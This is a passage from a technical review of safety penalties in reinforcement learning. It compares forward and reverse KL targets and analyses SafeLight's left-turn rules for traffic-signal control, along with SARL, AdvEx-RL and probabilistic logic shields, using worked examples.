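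The Wasserstein distance depends on distances between the four phases, which somebody has to invent. If every pair of phases is 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals the probability of phase 1, which is 0.455, for both the uniform and the rescaled target. Its gradient on that phase's advantage is π(a)·(1 − π(a))/τ, so it too vanishes near certainty. If the distance is the difference between phase numbers, the result for the uniform target is 1.08. Swapping the numbers of phases 2 and 4 changes it to 0.74, although nothing at the crossroads has changed. Chan and colleagues also point out that computing a Wasserstein distance generally requires solving an optimisation problem, while KL can be estimated from samples. The arbitrary distances are the stronger objection here, because the computation is small with only four actions.

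### Pushing the policy away from an unsafe one

A designer can also train a policy to be as different as possible from a dangerous one. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) introduces a method called AdvEx-RL, which first trains an adversary policy that earns reward for causing safety violations. It then trains a safety policy to maximise KL(π_safe||π_adv). A separate policy performs the task, and the safety policy takes over whenever the adversary's value network predicts too high a safety cost for the chosen action.

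Increasing this divergence does not always reduce the chance of a violation, although Rahman and colleagues present a proof that it does. Suppose the adversary picks phase 1, the only dangerous phase, 90 per cent of the time. An agent that copies the adversary has a divergence of zero, while an agent that always picks phase 1 is more dangerous but has a higher divergence of ln(1/0.9), about 0.11.

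Very large divergences are more useful, because they require the agent to choose actions that the adversary almost never takes. Whether those actions are safe depends on the adversary, which Rahman and colleagues assume to be optimal after enough exploration. An adversary that has found one reliable way to crash may give a second dangerous action very little probability, and the safety policy would then move towards it. Rahman and colleagues also recognise that differing from the adversary doesn't by itself return the agent to a safe state, so they add an estimate of future safety costs to the objective.

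In three simulated navigation tasks, AdvEx-RL and seven other methods were all safe when nothing disturbed the agent. When the experimenters interfered with the agent's actions, most of the other methods got much worse, while AdvEx-RL kept a safety score above 75 per cent. The score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before a violation. These results are for the whole system, including the override, so they are only weak evidence about the effect of the divergence alone.

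Maximising the divergence from a hand-written unsafe policy has a further problem. If the unsafe policy always picks phase 1, its forward KL from the agent is −ln π(1), where π(1) is the agent's probability of picking phase 1. Maximising this pushes the advantage of phase 1 down at a rate of 1 − π(1) when τ = 1, so the push gets stronger as phase 1 becomes less likely, and it never stops. With the semantic loss the rate is π(1), so the push fades as the agent becomes safe. For a rule that people can write down, pulling the agent towards the allowed actions is simpler and more stable. AdvEx-RL makes more sense when designers can recognise an accident but can't say in advance which actions cause it, and when a simulator lets the adversary crash as often as training requires.

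### Experiments that compare the two directions

Researchers have compared forward and reverse KL mostly for ordinary policy improvement, where the target is a softmax of the action values and contains no rules. Chan and colleagues prove that reducing the reverse KL, averaged suitably over states, improves the policy, and they give an example where reducing the forward KL makes it worse. In their small tests with continuous actions, reverse KL often converged faster but sometimes got stuck on a poor solution. With forward KL, the policy stayed more varied and explored more of a maze, but the final policy was worse.

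Chan and colleagues found no significant difference with discrete actions. Their work grew out of Chan's thesis, *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2020), which also reports few consistent differences in discrete tests on OpenAI Gym tasks and MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Chan and colleagues suspect that their benchmarks mostly have a single peak of good actions, and they expect larger differences where there are several.

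*Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two divergences for continuous control. It calculates the bell curve that minimises forward KL directly from the target's mean and variance, then refines the policy with reverse KL. The combination earned up to 30 per cent more reward than the standard algorithm, which uses reverse KL alone. Forward KL alone did well on simpler tasks such as Hopper and Walker2D but was mediocre or worse on complex ones. Part of the combination's gain may come from replacing noisy gradient estimates with a direct calculation, and from the new value network that this requires. A signal controller with four phases gets no such benefit, because it can compute either divergence exactly by adding four terms.

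Other experiments use KL to keep each new policy close to the previous one, and there the direction hardly matters. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got almost the same performance and variance from both directions over 20 random seeds. *CPGD* (2025), a method for training language models, relies on the same near-equality and uses forward KL for practical reasons, such as avoiding an extra weighting of the samples. *FERPO* (2026) supports this for small steps by proving that if one direction is at most δ for two bell-curve policies, the other is at most δ·exp(1 + 2δ), which is 0.028 for δ = 0.01.

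A rule target is usually much further from the agent's policy than a small policy step is. For the smoothed target in the example, the divergence is 0.63 in one direction and 1.45 in the other, and the agent gives phase 1 about 45 times the probability that the target does. The findings about small steps therefore don't apply to a safety term.

Two recent studies of language models reach opposite conclusions. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL towards a reference model worked better on mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the output too random. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), forward KL did significantly better with a heuristic target derived from the current policy. The paper attributes this to reverse KL forcing the model to imitate an imperfect target too strictly.

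The second case is closer to the rescaled target, which also comes from the current policy. But the paper's argument for forward KL is that it leaves the model free to explore beyond the target, and a safety rule forbids some of what lies there. Both studies, like the comparisons in continuous control, measured task performance rather than violations.

For a small set of discrete actions, the experiments give little reason to expect the direction of the KL divergence to affect the agent's reward. The stronger arguments for choosing a direction come from the formulas. With a yes/no rule, forward KL to the rescaled target needs no smoothing, does not penalize how the agent ranks the allowed actions, and still has a strong gradient when the agent is confident and wrong.

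## A KL penalty on advantages in a Q-learning loss: SafeLight

SafeLight uses forward KL, with the rule target as the first argument and the network's advantages as the second. Du and colleagues presented it at the 2023 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, alongside versions that apply the same traffic rules to the reward, the network's input or the chosen action. They tested these versions at the same simulated intersections, so their results compare the loss term with the alternatives.

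### The left-turn rules

The safety rules decide whether a signal should offer a permitted left turn, a protected one, or both at different points of the same cycle. They come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* (2008). The manual recognises the protected turn as the safest, but its extra phase adds lost time to every cycle and may make other traffic wait longer. The permitted turn uses green time most efficiently.

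The *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* lists six factors for this decision: the volumes of turning and oncoming traffic, number of oncoming lanes, cycle length, speed of oncoming traffic, sight distance and crash history. The engineer follows a flowchart to find the least restrictive mode that suits the intersection. For example, crash history favours a fully protected turn if the records show that the permitted turn probably causes more than 3.0 crashes a year on average. The threshold for the combined mode is 1.3.

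Engineers use this flowchart to design a signal, but Du and colleagues turn guidelines from the manual into a program, the safety model π_H(s), that checks the current traffic whenever the agent picks an action. If the turn is only permitted and oncoming vehicles are approaching too fast, the program marks the action as unsafe and calls for a protected turn. A limit of 45 miles per hour makes sense for designing a signal that thousands of drivers will use, but it is a weaker guide to whether a particular turn is dangerous.

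### The loss function

Du and colleagues start from a controller that Liang and colleagues published in 2019, a dueling double deep Q-network, or 3DQN. A grid of square cells covers the intersection, and the network receives the position and speed of any vehicle in each cell. The reward depends on how long vehicles have waited. SafeLight-Loss, the version with the loss term, trains this network on

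J = λ₁·Σ_s P(s)·( Q_target(s,a) − Q(s,a;θ) )² + λ₂·Δ

Δ = KL( Â(π_H(s)) || A(s,a;θ) )

The first part is the squared temporal-difference error, with Q_target taken from double Q-learning. In the second part, Â(π_H(s)) is the rule target p, which Du and colleagues call the desired safe advantage distribution. A(s,a;θ) stands for the network's advantages, normalised over the actions to form a distribution.

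For each step in a training batch, the program computes the temporal-difference error as usual, and then the safety model checks the action. If the action is safe, Δ is zero and the network learns from waiting time alone. If it is unsafe, the program builds the target from the safety model's result, computes the divergence and adds it to the loss with weight λ₂. Only the ratio of λ₂ to λ₁ affects where the loss is lowest.

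The paper's main text does not specify how to normalise the advantages, how much probability the target gives to each action, or the values of λ₁ and λ₂, all of which affect training. A softmax is the natural way to normalise the advantages, but it needs a temperature. With two actions and a yes/no rule, the target must put all the probability on the allowed action. With more actions, different targets would fit the paper's description, such as a uniform one or a rescaled one.

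### The other versions

The four points of entry give five versions, for which Du and colleagues list these advantages and drawbacks:

| Version | What it changes | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLight-Act | Turns an unsafe permitted turn red | Keeps safety separate from learning about delay; needs few changes to the agent; works well with few conflicting vehicles, as at night | Frequent corrections disturb training |
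| SafeLight-Loss | Adds the divergence to the loss | One network learns both objectives | Needs new weights for each intersection |
| SafeLight-R | Adds the divergence to the reward | Simple and direct, since reward drives learning | Depends heavily on how the reward is designed; no proof of convergence |
| SafeLight-S&Loss and SafeLight-S&R | Also feed the safety model's verdict to the network | Richer input | Useless without a safety term in the loss or the reward |

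The paper's main method is closer to SafeLight-Act than to the loss term. Du and colleagues describe SafeLight as residual reinforcement learning, in which a hand-designed controller corrects a learned controller's actions.

The reward version needs care from anyone who wants to copy it. The paper gives the new reward as

R̃(s,a) = R(s,a) + λ·KL( Â(π_H(s)) || A(s,a;θ) )

and calls the second part a penalty. With a positive λ, however, the agent would earn more the further its preferences were from the rules. Either λ is negative or the plus sign is a misprint.

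### Two simulated intersections

Du and colleagues ran their experiments on two intersections in SUMO, a traffic simulator that models each vehicle separately. One intersection is synthetic, with four approaches and twelve movements. The other is a copy of a junction on Bachemer Straße in Cologne, with eight approaching lanes and real traffic flows. Both have permitted left turns and U-turns. The researchers assume that the sensors detect vehicles accurately and that all vehicles brake at the same rate.

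To produce collisions, Du and colleagues raised the probability that drivers ignore conflicting vehicles already in the intersection. This imitates aggressive driving and produces far more crashes than real records would contain. The number of crashes per run therefore does not predict anything about a real street. The results are useful only for comparing controllers under this kind of driver error.

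Collision counts from SUMO also vary widely with its settings. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for traffic-signal controllers, describes SUMO traffic as collision-free by construction, because vehicles about to crash at junctions make emergency stops instead. It therefore counts near-crashes, in which a vehicle comes within 1.5 seconds of hitting the one in front. *Slower but Faster* (2026), however, records collisions in SUMO. In one road network with strong surges in demand, it reports 36.6 collisions per run under actuated control, which adjusts green times to detected vehicles. AcoLight, another controller in that comparison, had at most 0.3 in any condition.

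Comparing SafeLight's collision counts with those from another paper would therefore be a mistake. The near-crash measure in *Sim2Signal* could not replace these counts, because it covers only rear-end conflicts, and the left-turn rules are meant to prevent conflicts between vehicles that cross each other's paths.

Du and colleagues compare SafeLight with a fixed-time signal, the unmodified 3DQN controller and two earlier methods with a safety objective, Syn-R and Syn-Q. Syn-R uses a weighted sum of rewards for traffic flow and safety. Syn-Q learns separate Q-values for the two objectives and chooses actions by their weighted sum.

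### Collisions and delay

The most complete figures come from a test of whether SafeLight works with a different learning algorithm. Du and colleagues replaced 3DQN with IPPO, an actor-critic method, at the synthetic intersection and let the agent switch to any phase next. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLight-R | 16.60 | 0.0 |
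| SafeLight-Act | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| Syn-R | 20.02 | 0.8 |
| SafeLight-Loss | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| Fixed-time | 27.38 | 7.0 |
| Syn-Q | 25.47 | 7.3 |
| 3DQN without safety rules | 10.66 | 24.5 |

Compared with the controller without safety rules, SafeLight-Loss had 84 per cent fewer collisions and 23 per cent more delay. SafeLight-R, the reward version, had no collisions but 56 per cent more delay. The loss term removed about 21 collisions per run and added 2.4 units of delay. Switching to the reward version removed the remaining 3.8 collisions and added another 3.5 units. Compared with the fixed-time signal, SafeLight-Loss had 46 per cent fewer collisions and about half the delay.

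If the goal is to have no collisions, as the paper's title suggests, the loss term did worst of the three SafeLight versions in the table. But Du and colleagues report only one result for it and do not show how collisions and delay change with λ₂. A larger weight might have brought SafeLight-Loss close to zero collisions at a delay similar to the other two, or it might have made training unstable. We therefore cannot tell from the table whether the remaining collisions come from the method or from the choice of weight.

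The table is about IPPO, but its last row, the controller without safety rules, is labelled 3DQN, and no row shows IPPO on its own. If the label is right, some of the improvement may come from the change of algorithm rather than from the rules. The comparison between the three SafeLight versions avoids this problem because they all use IPPO. The main text gives the loss only in its Q-learning form and does not explain how Du and colleagues adapted it to an actor-critic method.

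SafeLight-Act averaged 0.2 collisions over ten runs, or two in total. If each collision were equally likely to happen under SafeLight-Act or SafeLight-R, both would happen under SafeLight-Act a quarter of the time, so the difference between the two versions may well be due to chance. SafeLight-Loss had 38 collisions in total, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large unless the collisions cluster heavily in a few runs. The table does not report the spread between runs.

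Du and colleagues ran the 3DQN experiments in three settings: the synthetic intersection with a fixed cycle, the Cologne intersection with a fixed cycle, and the Cologne intersection with a free choice of phase. They plot most of these results without giving numbers. The unmodified 3DQN controller had the most collisions in every setting, more than the fixed-time signal and every version of SafeLight. Compared with 3DQN, SafeLight-Act reduced collisions by 94 per cent at the synthetic intersection and 86 per cent at the Cologne one. SafeLight-R reduced them by 99.3 per cent at the synthetic intersection, which is evidently the source of the paper's claim of a reduction of over 99 per cent.

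SafeLight-Loss and SafeLight-Act performed relatively well both with a fixed cycle and with a free choice of phase. Letting the agent choose any phase generally caused more collisions, and Syn-R, which did well with a fixed cycle, failed to keep them low. At the Cologne intersection with a fixed cycle, SafeLight-Loss reached its best performance fastest, but SafeLight-Act had the best combination of safety and waiting time. Adding the safety model's output to the network's input brought no visible improvement.

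### Crashes that the rules did not cover

SafeLight-Act blocks an unsafe left turn even when the agent selects it, so it should have prevented every collision that the left-turn rules describe. Du and colleagues replayed the remaining collisions and found they involved a yellow light. In one case, a vehicle turned left on green while an oncoming vehicle entered on yellow. In another, a vehicle entered on yellow and was still in the intersection when the light turned red and conflicting traffic started to move.

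The left-turn rules did not cover these cases, so a loss term based on them does not either. Du and colleagues name yellow and red timing as rules to add. The *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* already discusses one such danger, the yellow trap, in which a driver waiting to turn left sees a yellow light, assumes that oncoming drivers see one too, and turns in front of them. SafeLight-R avoided some collisions that happened under SafeLight-Act, perhaps because its agent learned to choose other phases earlier, but Du and colleagues do not test this explanation.

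SafeLight also considers whether blocking a turn could lead to danger later. It argues that if oncoming traffic never lets up, the turning drivers will wait for the next protected phase. This argument works for a fixed cycle, where that phase is certain to arrive. It is weaker when the agent can choose any phase, because the agent could delay the protected turn for a long time.

Du and colleagues also do not compare forward with reverse KL, or different ways of building the target. Each simulation has a single intersection and no added sensor errors. They do not test whether the trained network stays safe in traffic unlike its training data, which would be useful to know because the method relies on what the network has learned.

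### Later work on traffic signals

Traffic-signal papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly handle safety in other ways. Several build timing rules into the agent's actions. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the phases follow a fixed order and the agent chooses only the length of each green, between 15 and 60 seconds. *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) proposes masking actions so that, until a phase has been green for a minimum time, the agent can only keep it.

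*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) lets the agent request a phase every four seconds. A separate controller switches phases only if the timing rules allow it, including a minimum green of 20 seconds. A program can check such rules with just a clock, so there is little reason to teach them to the network through a penalty that might not fully enforce them.

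*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) is closer to SafeLight-Loss because it also adds a weighted penalty to training. Its weight is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the agents exceed a limit on violations and falls when they stay within it, so no one has to choose a fixed weight by hand for each intersection. The three constraints, GreenTime, GreenSkip and PhaseSkip, keep the signals close to real-world practice but do not target collisions directly.

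*Constrained traffic signal control under competing public transport priority requests* (2025) likewise treats the problem as maximising reward within limits. It covers the dilemma zone, the stretch of road where a driver who sees the light turn yellow can neither stop comfortably nor get through in time. This is close to the kind of conflict that SafeLight's left-turn rules missed.

*VLMLight* (2025) uses the word safety differently, to mean handling unusual events such as an approaching ambulance. A language model looks at the scene and passes these events to a slower reasoning module, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy handles routine traffic. Emergency vehicles waited up to 65 per cent less than under reinforcement learning alone, and performance for other traffic fell by less than 1 per cent. Because VLMLight and SafeLight address different rules and measure different outcomes,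 these results provide little evidence about how well SafeLight's loss term works.

### What the term does to Q-values

In a Q-network, the safety term acts on the same numbers that are supposed to estimate future waiting time. A small example shows what happens to them. Action 1 is the permitted turn, which the rule forbids, and action 2 is the protected turn. Let their true returns be y₁ = −9 and y₂ = −10, in minutes of waiting. Suppose that the network can set Q₁ and Q₂ freely, that training samples both actions equally often and that the targets y₁ and y₂ stay fixed. The rule target gives action 2 a probability of 1, and the safety term is always on. Training then minimises

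L = ½(Q₁ − y₁)² + ½(Q₂ − y₂)² + λ·KL(p||π), with π = softmax(Q/τ)

The divergence equals −ln π₂, where π₂ is the probability that the softmax gives to action 2. V(s) is the same for both actions, so the softmax of the Q-values is also the softmax of the advantages. Using the forward KL gradient from the previous section and setting the slope of L to zero gives

Q₁ = y₁ − λπ₁/τ

Q₂ = y₂ + λπ₁/τ

Q₁ − Q₂ = (y₁ − y₂) − 2λπ₁/τ

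The two Q-values move towards each other by equal amounts. When they are level, π₁ is ½, and the last equation becomes y₁ − y₂ = λ/τ. The agent's first choice therefore changes to the allowed action only if

y₁ − y₂ < λ/τ

The agent follows the rule only when breaking it saves less than λ/τ. The table gives the solutions for τ = 1, with each entry rounded separately.

| λ | Q₁, permitted turn | Q₂, protected turn | Q₁ − Q₂ |
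|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.00 | −10.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −9.30 | −9.70 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −9.50 | −9.50 | 0 |
| 2 | −9.75 | −9.25 | −0.51 |
| 10 | −10.41 | −8.59 | −1.81 |

At λ = 0.5, the forbidden turn's Q-value is still higher by about 0.40, so the agent will choose it whenever it isn't exploring. At λ = 2, the forbidden turn's Q-value is lower by about 0.51. SafeLight's squared error has no factor of ½, so λ in this example corresponds to λ₂/(2λ₁) in its loss.

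The threshold helps explain why Du and colleagues expect to need new weights for each intersection. A protected turn may hold up many more vehicles at a busy intersection, which widens the gap between y₁ and y₂. A weight that enforces the rule at a quiet intersection could then fail at the busy one, even though the rule and the danger are the same.

Once the term has an effect, Q no longer estimates the return. With λ = 2, the agent picks the protected turn and rates it at −9.25, but its actual return is −10. Q-learning then passes this error to earlier states. Suppose the previous step had a reward of −2 and γ is 0.9. If the agent will make the protected turn, the target for that step should be −2 + 0.9·(−10) = −11, but the network uses −10.32.

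With λ = 10, the target is −9.73, which is better than the −10.10 the agent would get by breaking the rule. The network thus predicts less waiting than any choice in this example can deliver. An agent that plans with these values may even favor situations where the rule applies, because the safety term overstates their value. In an actual run, the targets would also shift, since they come from the network's own estimates, and the errors could build up over several steps.

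If the weight is too small to change the agent's choice, the value estimate is too low instead of too high. At λ = 0.5 the agent still makes the permitted turn but values it at −9.30 instead of −9, so earlier states look slightly worse. The agent might then avoid some of the situations where it would break the rule. This is a side effect of the inaccurate estimate, and a larger weight reverses it.

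Equal sampling makes the problem look worse than it usually is. A Q-learning agent mostly takes its first choice. If it does so 95 per cent of the time, with the total number of samples unchanged and the safety term applied to every sample from this state, the threshold rises from λ/τ to about 5.3λ/τ. This is because the rarely tried action gets few corrections from real returns. With a gap of 1, even λ = 0.5 is then enough to make the protected turn the first choice.

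Most of the error also falls on the action the agent rarely takes. When λ = 2 and the protected turn has the higher value, the solution is Q₁ = −11.71 and Q₂ = −9.86. The overestimate that reaches earlier states is 0.14 per step before discounting, instead of 0.75. The forbidden turn's value is far too low, but this does little harm as long as the rule continues to apply. A replay memory full of older experience would give results between this case and equal sampling.

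SafeLight switches the term off for safe actions, which changes the result again. Suppose the term is on only when the network's current first choice is unsafe. With equal sampling and λ = 2, the term raises the protected turn's Q-value above that of the permitted turn, which the rule forbids, and then switches off. The temporal-difference error then pulls the Q-values back towards −9 and −10 until the permitted turn is ahead and the term switches on again. For small updates, both values stay close to −9.50, and the permitted turn is ahead about half of the time. In general, this share is τ/λ times the gap between the Q-values learned without the term, so a weight of 10 reduces it to a tenth, not to zero.

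If the switch instead depends on the action recorded in the replay memory, the penalty applies only to samples of the forbidden turn. With equal sampling, this halves the effective weight and lowers the threshold to λ/(2τ). The term then stays active even when the protected turn has the higher value, so the two values can settle.

A real network cannot set the two Q-values freely either, because it uses the same parameters for many states. Lowering the value of a permitted turn in fast traffic may also lower it in slow traffic, where the rule allows permitted turns. The agent would then protect turns that don't need protection, and vehicles would wait longer for no gain in safety. The trained Q-values also mix waiting time with the penalty, so traffic engineers who want to predict waiting times would need a separate estimate.

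## Safety terms in actor-critic and logic-based training

SafeLight's safety term acts on the Q-values, so the network stops predicting waiting time accurately once the term takes effect. Actor-critic agents can avoid this because the actor and the critic each have a loss of their own. The designer adds the safety term to the actor's loss and leaves the critic's alone:

L_actor = −Â·log π(a|s) + λ·L_safety

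The critic still estimates the reward the agent will earn under its current policy, regardless of how the safety term changes that policy.

Take the left turn again. The permitted turn, which the rule forbids, has a return of −9, and the protected turn has a return of −10. Let π₂ be the probability of the protected turn and L_safety be −ln π₂. On average, the actor's updates reduce

9·(1 − π₂) + 10·π₂ − λ·ln π₂

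This is lowest at π₂ = λ when λ is at most 1, and at π₂ = 1 when λ is larger. With λ = 0.5, the agent makes each turn half the time and the critic settles at −9.5. With λ = 2, the agent always makes the protected turn and the critic settles at −10. Both values are correct, whereas the Q-network in the SafeLight example gave the protected turn a value of −9.25 with the same weight.

A separate critic doesn't make the weight easier to choose. If the protected turn added four minutes instead of one, the actor would need λ = 4 to follow the rule every time, and with λ = 1 it would do so only a quarter of the time. In many programs the actor and critic also share most of their layers, so the safety term can still disturb the features the critic uses, though the critic's own loss keeps correcting its output.

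### SARL: imitating a second agent

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, add a distance to the actor's loss, but no one writes the target. A second agent, the safe agent, learns it. People only supply a measure of side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task did not call for, and the safe agent trains with that measure as its reward. Its action probabilities π_safe take the place of the rule target p:

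L = L_PPO + β·D(π, π_safe)

L_PPO is the loss of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy. The gradient of the distance D updates only the task agent. The safe agent trains on its own copies of the environment and never receives the task reward.

As with the adversary in AdvEx-RL, nobody has to list the dangerous actions in advance. But people can't check the learned target by reading it. A traffic engineer can read a rule and see that it forbids phase 1 while a vehicle is crossing, but would have to test the safe agent in many states to learn what it discourages.

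For D, Miret and colleagues tried the Jensen-Shannon divergence and a version of the Wasserstein distance that compares summaries of the two agents' behaviour. They rejected KL because it has no upper limit and isn't symmetric. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most ln 2, so with β = 0.01 the term adds at most 0.01·ln 2, or about 0.007, to the loss in any state. The PPO entropy bonus in the same program also has a weight of 0.01. A term this small can probably decide between two nearly equal actions, but it is unlikely to outweigh a clear gain in reward.

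The experiments used SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent either removes unwanted cells (prune) or creates new patterns in marked squares (append). In "still" levels, patterns change only if the agent disturbs them, while in "dynamic" levels they also change on their own. SafeLife measures side effects after the episode ends, once the patterns have had time to settle. The baseline was a PPO agent that lost reward for each side effect during training.

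Miret and colleagues plot their scores and describe the comparisons in words. The table compares SARL with the baseline.

| Task | Performance of SARL on the task | Side effects of SARL |
|---|---|---|
| Prune, still | Equally long episodes, slightly more of the possible reward | Slightly more |
| Append, still | About equal, with slightly shorter episodes for Jensen-Shannon | About equal |
| Prune, dynamic | Better; the baseline never learns the task | More; the baseline causes very few |
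| Append, dynamic | Better if both agents train from scratch, equal with a transferred safe agent | About equal with a transferred safe agent |

SARL's advantage is in completing the task. Miret and colleagues don't claim fewer side effects than the baseline in any of the four tasks. In the dynamic prune task, the baseline caused little damage because it did very little. The experiments also lack a PPO agent with no side-effect penalty, so it is impossible to say how much damage the distance term prevented.

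The rule for choosing which agents to report also favours task performance. Every 100,000 steps, the program tested the current agent on 100 fixed levels and kept the best one so far. The published plots show the agents with the shortest episodes on those levels, so they leave out any agent that finished slightly later but left more of the grid intact.

The transfer tests are the most original part of the work. Miret and colleagues froze a safe agent trained on one still task, lowered β to 0.005, and used the agent to guide task agents on other tasks. For the dynamic levels, they picked the less similar source, so the safe agent from still prune guided dynamic append, and the one from still append guided dynamic prune. The results mostly matched those of safe agents trained alongside the task agent, except on dynamic append, where training both from scratch gave shorter episodes and slightly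 more reward.

This suggests that one safe agent can serve several tasks, which would save a lot of training. However, the safe agent may have learned only to do very little, because an agent that does nothing in a still level causes no side effects. That behavior would transfer to any task, and the distance term would then discourage activity in general rather than damage specifically.

### Probabilistic Logic Policy Gradient: a shield and a loss together

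In the method of Yang and colleagues, people do write the rules. The shield turns the policy π into the graded target from the four-phase example, so each action's new probability is proportional to π(a)·q(a), where q(a) is its probability of being safe. The agent acts on this shielded policy, π⁺, and training reduces

L = −Â·log π⁺(a|s) − α·log P⁺(safe|s)

where P⁺(safe|s) is the probability that an action drawn from π⁺ is safe. The first term is the ordinary actor loss with π⁺ in place of π. The second is a semantic loss, with α as the penalty weight. (The paper combines the two in a formula for the gradient of the return, where the second term has a sign that would make the policy less safe. The surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

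The second term, the semantic loss, is needed because the shield only makes risky actions less likely. If accelerating towards an obstacle earns a lot of reward and happens to go well, the first term makes the agent more likely to do it again. The semantic loss counteracts this.

It stops working when the rules give certain answers. Substituting π⁺ into the probability of safety gives

P⁺(safe) = Σ_a π(a)·q(a)² / Σ_a π(a)·q(a)

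If every q(a) is 0 or 1, then q(a)² equals q(a), so the fraction's numerator and denominator are equal for any policy. P⁺(safe) is therefore always 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the gradient.

The first term doesn't teach the network to avoid the forbidden action either. With a yes/no rule against phase 1, π⁺ is a softmax over phases 2, 3 and 4 only. The advantage of phase 1 doesn't appear in it, so it gets no direct gradient, although it may drift as training changes the rest of the network. The agent is safe as long as the shield runs, but without it the untouched policy would pick phase 1 with a probability of 0.455. To make the network itself avoid phase 1, the designer would have to calculate the semantic loss from π, before the shield is applied.

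Even with uncertain rules, the loss gives the smallest gradient for actions that are most certain to be unsafe. At τ = 1, the gradient on phase 1's advantage is 0.128 if the phase is safe with probability 0.28, but 0.038 if that probability is 0.05, because the shield has already removed most of the risk. This is sensible if the agent will always have its shield, but the underlying trained policy may still favour the worst actions.

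### What the ablation found

Yang and colleagues tested the two parts separately in three games, each with an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars without walking into fires. In Pacman, the fires move, and in Car Racing, a car has to stay off the grass. The table shows total violations over 600,000 training steps, averaged over five runs and scaled to be comparable within a row. "Neither" is plain PPO.

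| Game | Neither | Loss only, perfect sensors | Shield only, perfect sensors | Both, perfect sensors | Loss only, noisy sensors | Shield only, noisy sensors | Both, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
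| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

In Stars and Pacman, the shield improves safety more than the loss does. This is partly because the score includes violations from the first step of training, when the shield already works but the agent has not yet learned anything from the loss. In Pacman, adding the loss to the shield does not improve safety further, and with noisy sensors in Pacman 1 it also lowers the return from 0.84 to 0.71.

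The order is reversed in Car Racing. With perfect sensors in Car Racing 1, the loss alone beats the loss combined with the shield on both measures, with a return of 1.00 against 0.62 and violations of 0.14 against 0.21. The rules depend only on whether there is grass beside or in front of the car, not on its speed, so a car sliding towards the grass will reach it even if its next action satisfies them. The shield can only apply these rules one action at a time, while the loss leaves the agent free to learn from reward how the car moves.

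The Car Racing results with perfect sensors are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Perfect sensors make every rule in that game a yes/no rule, so the loss should vanish and "both" should match "shield only". Instead, violations fall from 0.58 with "shield only" to 0.21 with "both" in one version, and from 0.32 to 0.17 in the other. Some of the drop may be chance, because Yang and colleagues tried several values of α in each game and kept the one with the fewest violations, while the shield alone had only one attempt. Alternatively, their program may calculate the loss from π before the shield is applied, in which case the loss doesn't vanish.

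Yang and colleagues report that, with perfect sensors, the combination had 24.7 per cent fewer violations than the loss alone and 10.8 per cent fewer than the shield alone. With noisy sensors, the figures are 25.5 and 15.5 per cent. Averaging the rows above gives larger relative reductions of 35 and 24 per cent with perfect sensors, and 41 and 34 per cent with noisy ones. The published percentages are closer to differences between the scaled scores, so it is better to rely on the table.

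Rules that looked further ahead also reduced violations. In Pacman, the violation score was 0.82 with a program that looked one step ahead, 0.65 with two steps and 0.57 with three, and the return rose slightly each time. However, the time needed to evaluate the rules grew from 0.01 seconds for one step to 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four, because the program had to consider many more positions.

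### SMARL: the logic penalty in Q-learning

A Q-learning agent has no actor loss to which the penalty could attach. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add it to the temporal-difference loss. Their framework, Shielded Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning or SMARL, gives each agent its own logic program. The loss for one agent is

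L = average of [ ( r + γ·X − Q(s,a;θ) )² − α·log P⁺(safe|s) ]

In Q-learning, X is the highest Q-value in the next state. In SARSA, a related algorithm, X is the Q-value of the action the agent takes next.

The safety term depends on the Q-values only through the policy. The network outputs Q-values, a softmax turns them into π, the shield turns π into π⁺, and π⁺ determines P⁺(safe|s). Each step is differentiable, so the gradient reaches θ by the chain rule. If phase 1 is safe with probability 0.28 and the Q-values differ by the same amounts as the advantages, a small gradient step lowers the Q-value of phase 1 at a rate of 0.128 and raises those of phases 2, 3 and 4 at rates of 0.065, 0.039 and 0.024. The Q-values are also the agent's estimates of return, so the penalty distorts those estimates, as it does in SafeLight.

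If the agent explores by taking its top-rated action except for occasional random moves, the action probabilities stay constant until a different action takes the lead. The penalty's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the penalty would have an effect only if the program calculated it from a separate softmax. Chatterji and Acar test both this kind of exploration and the softmax kind.

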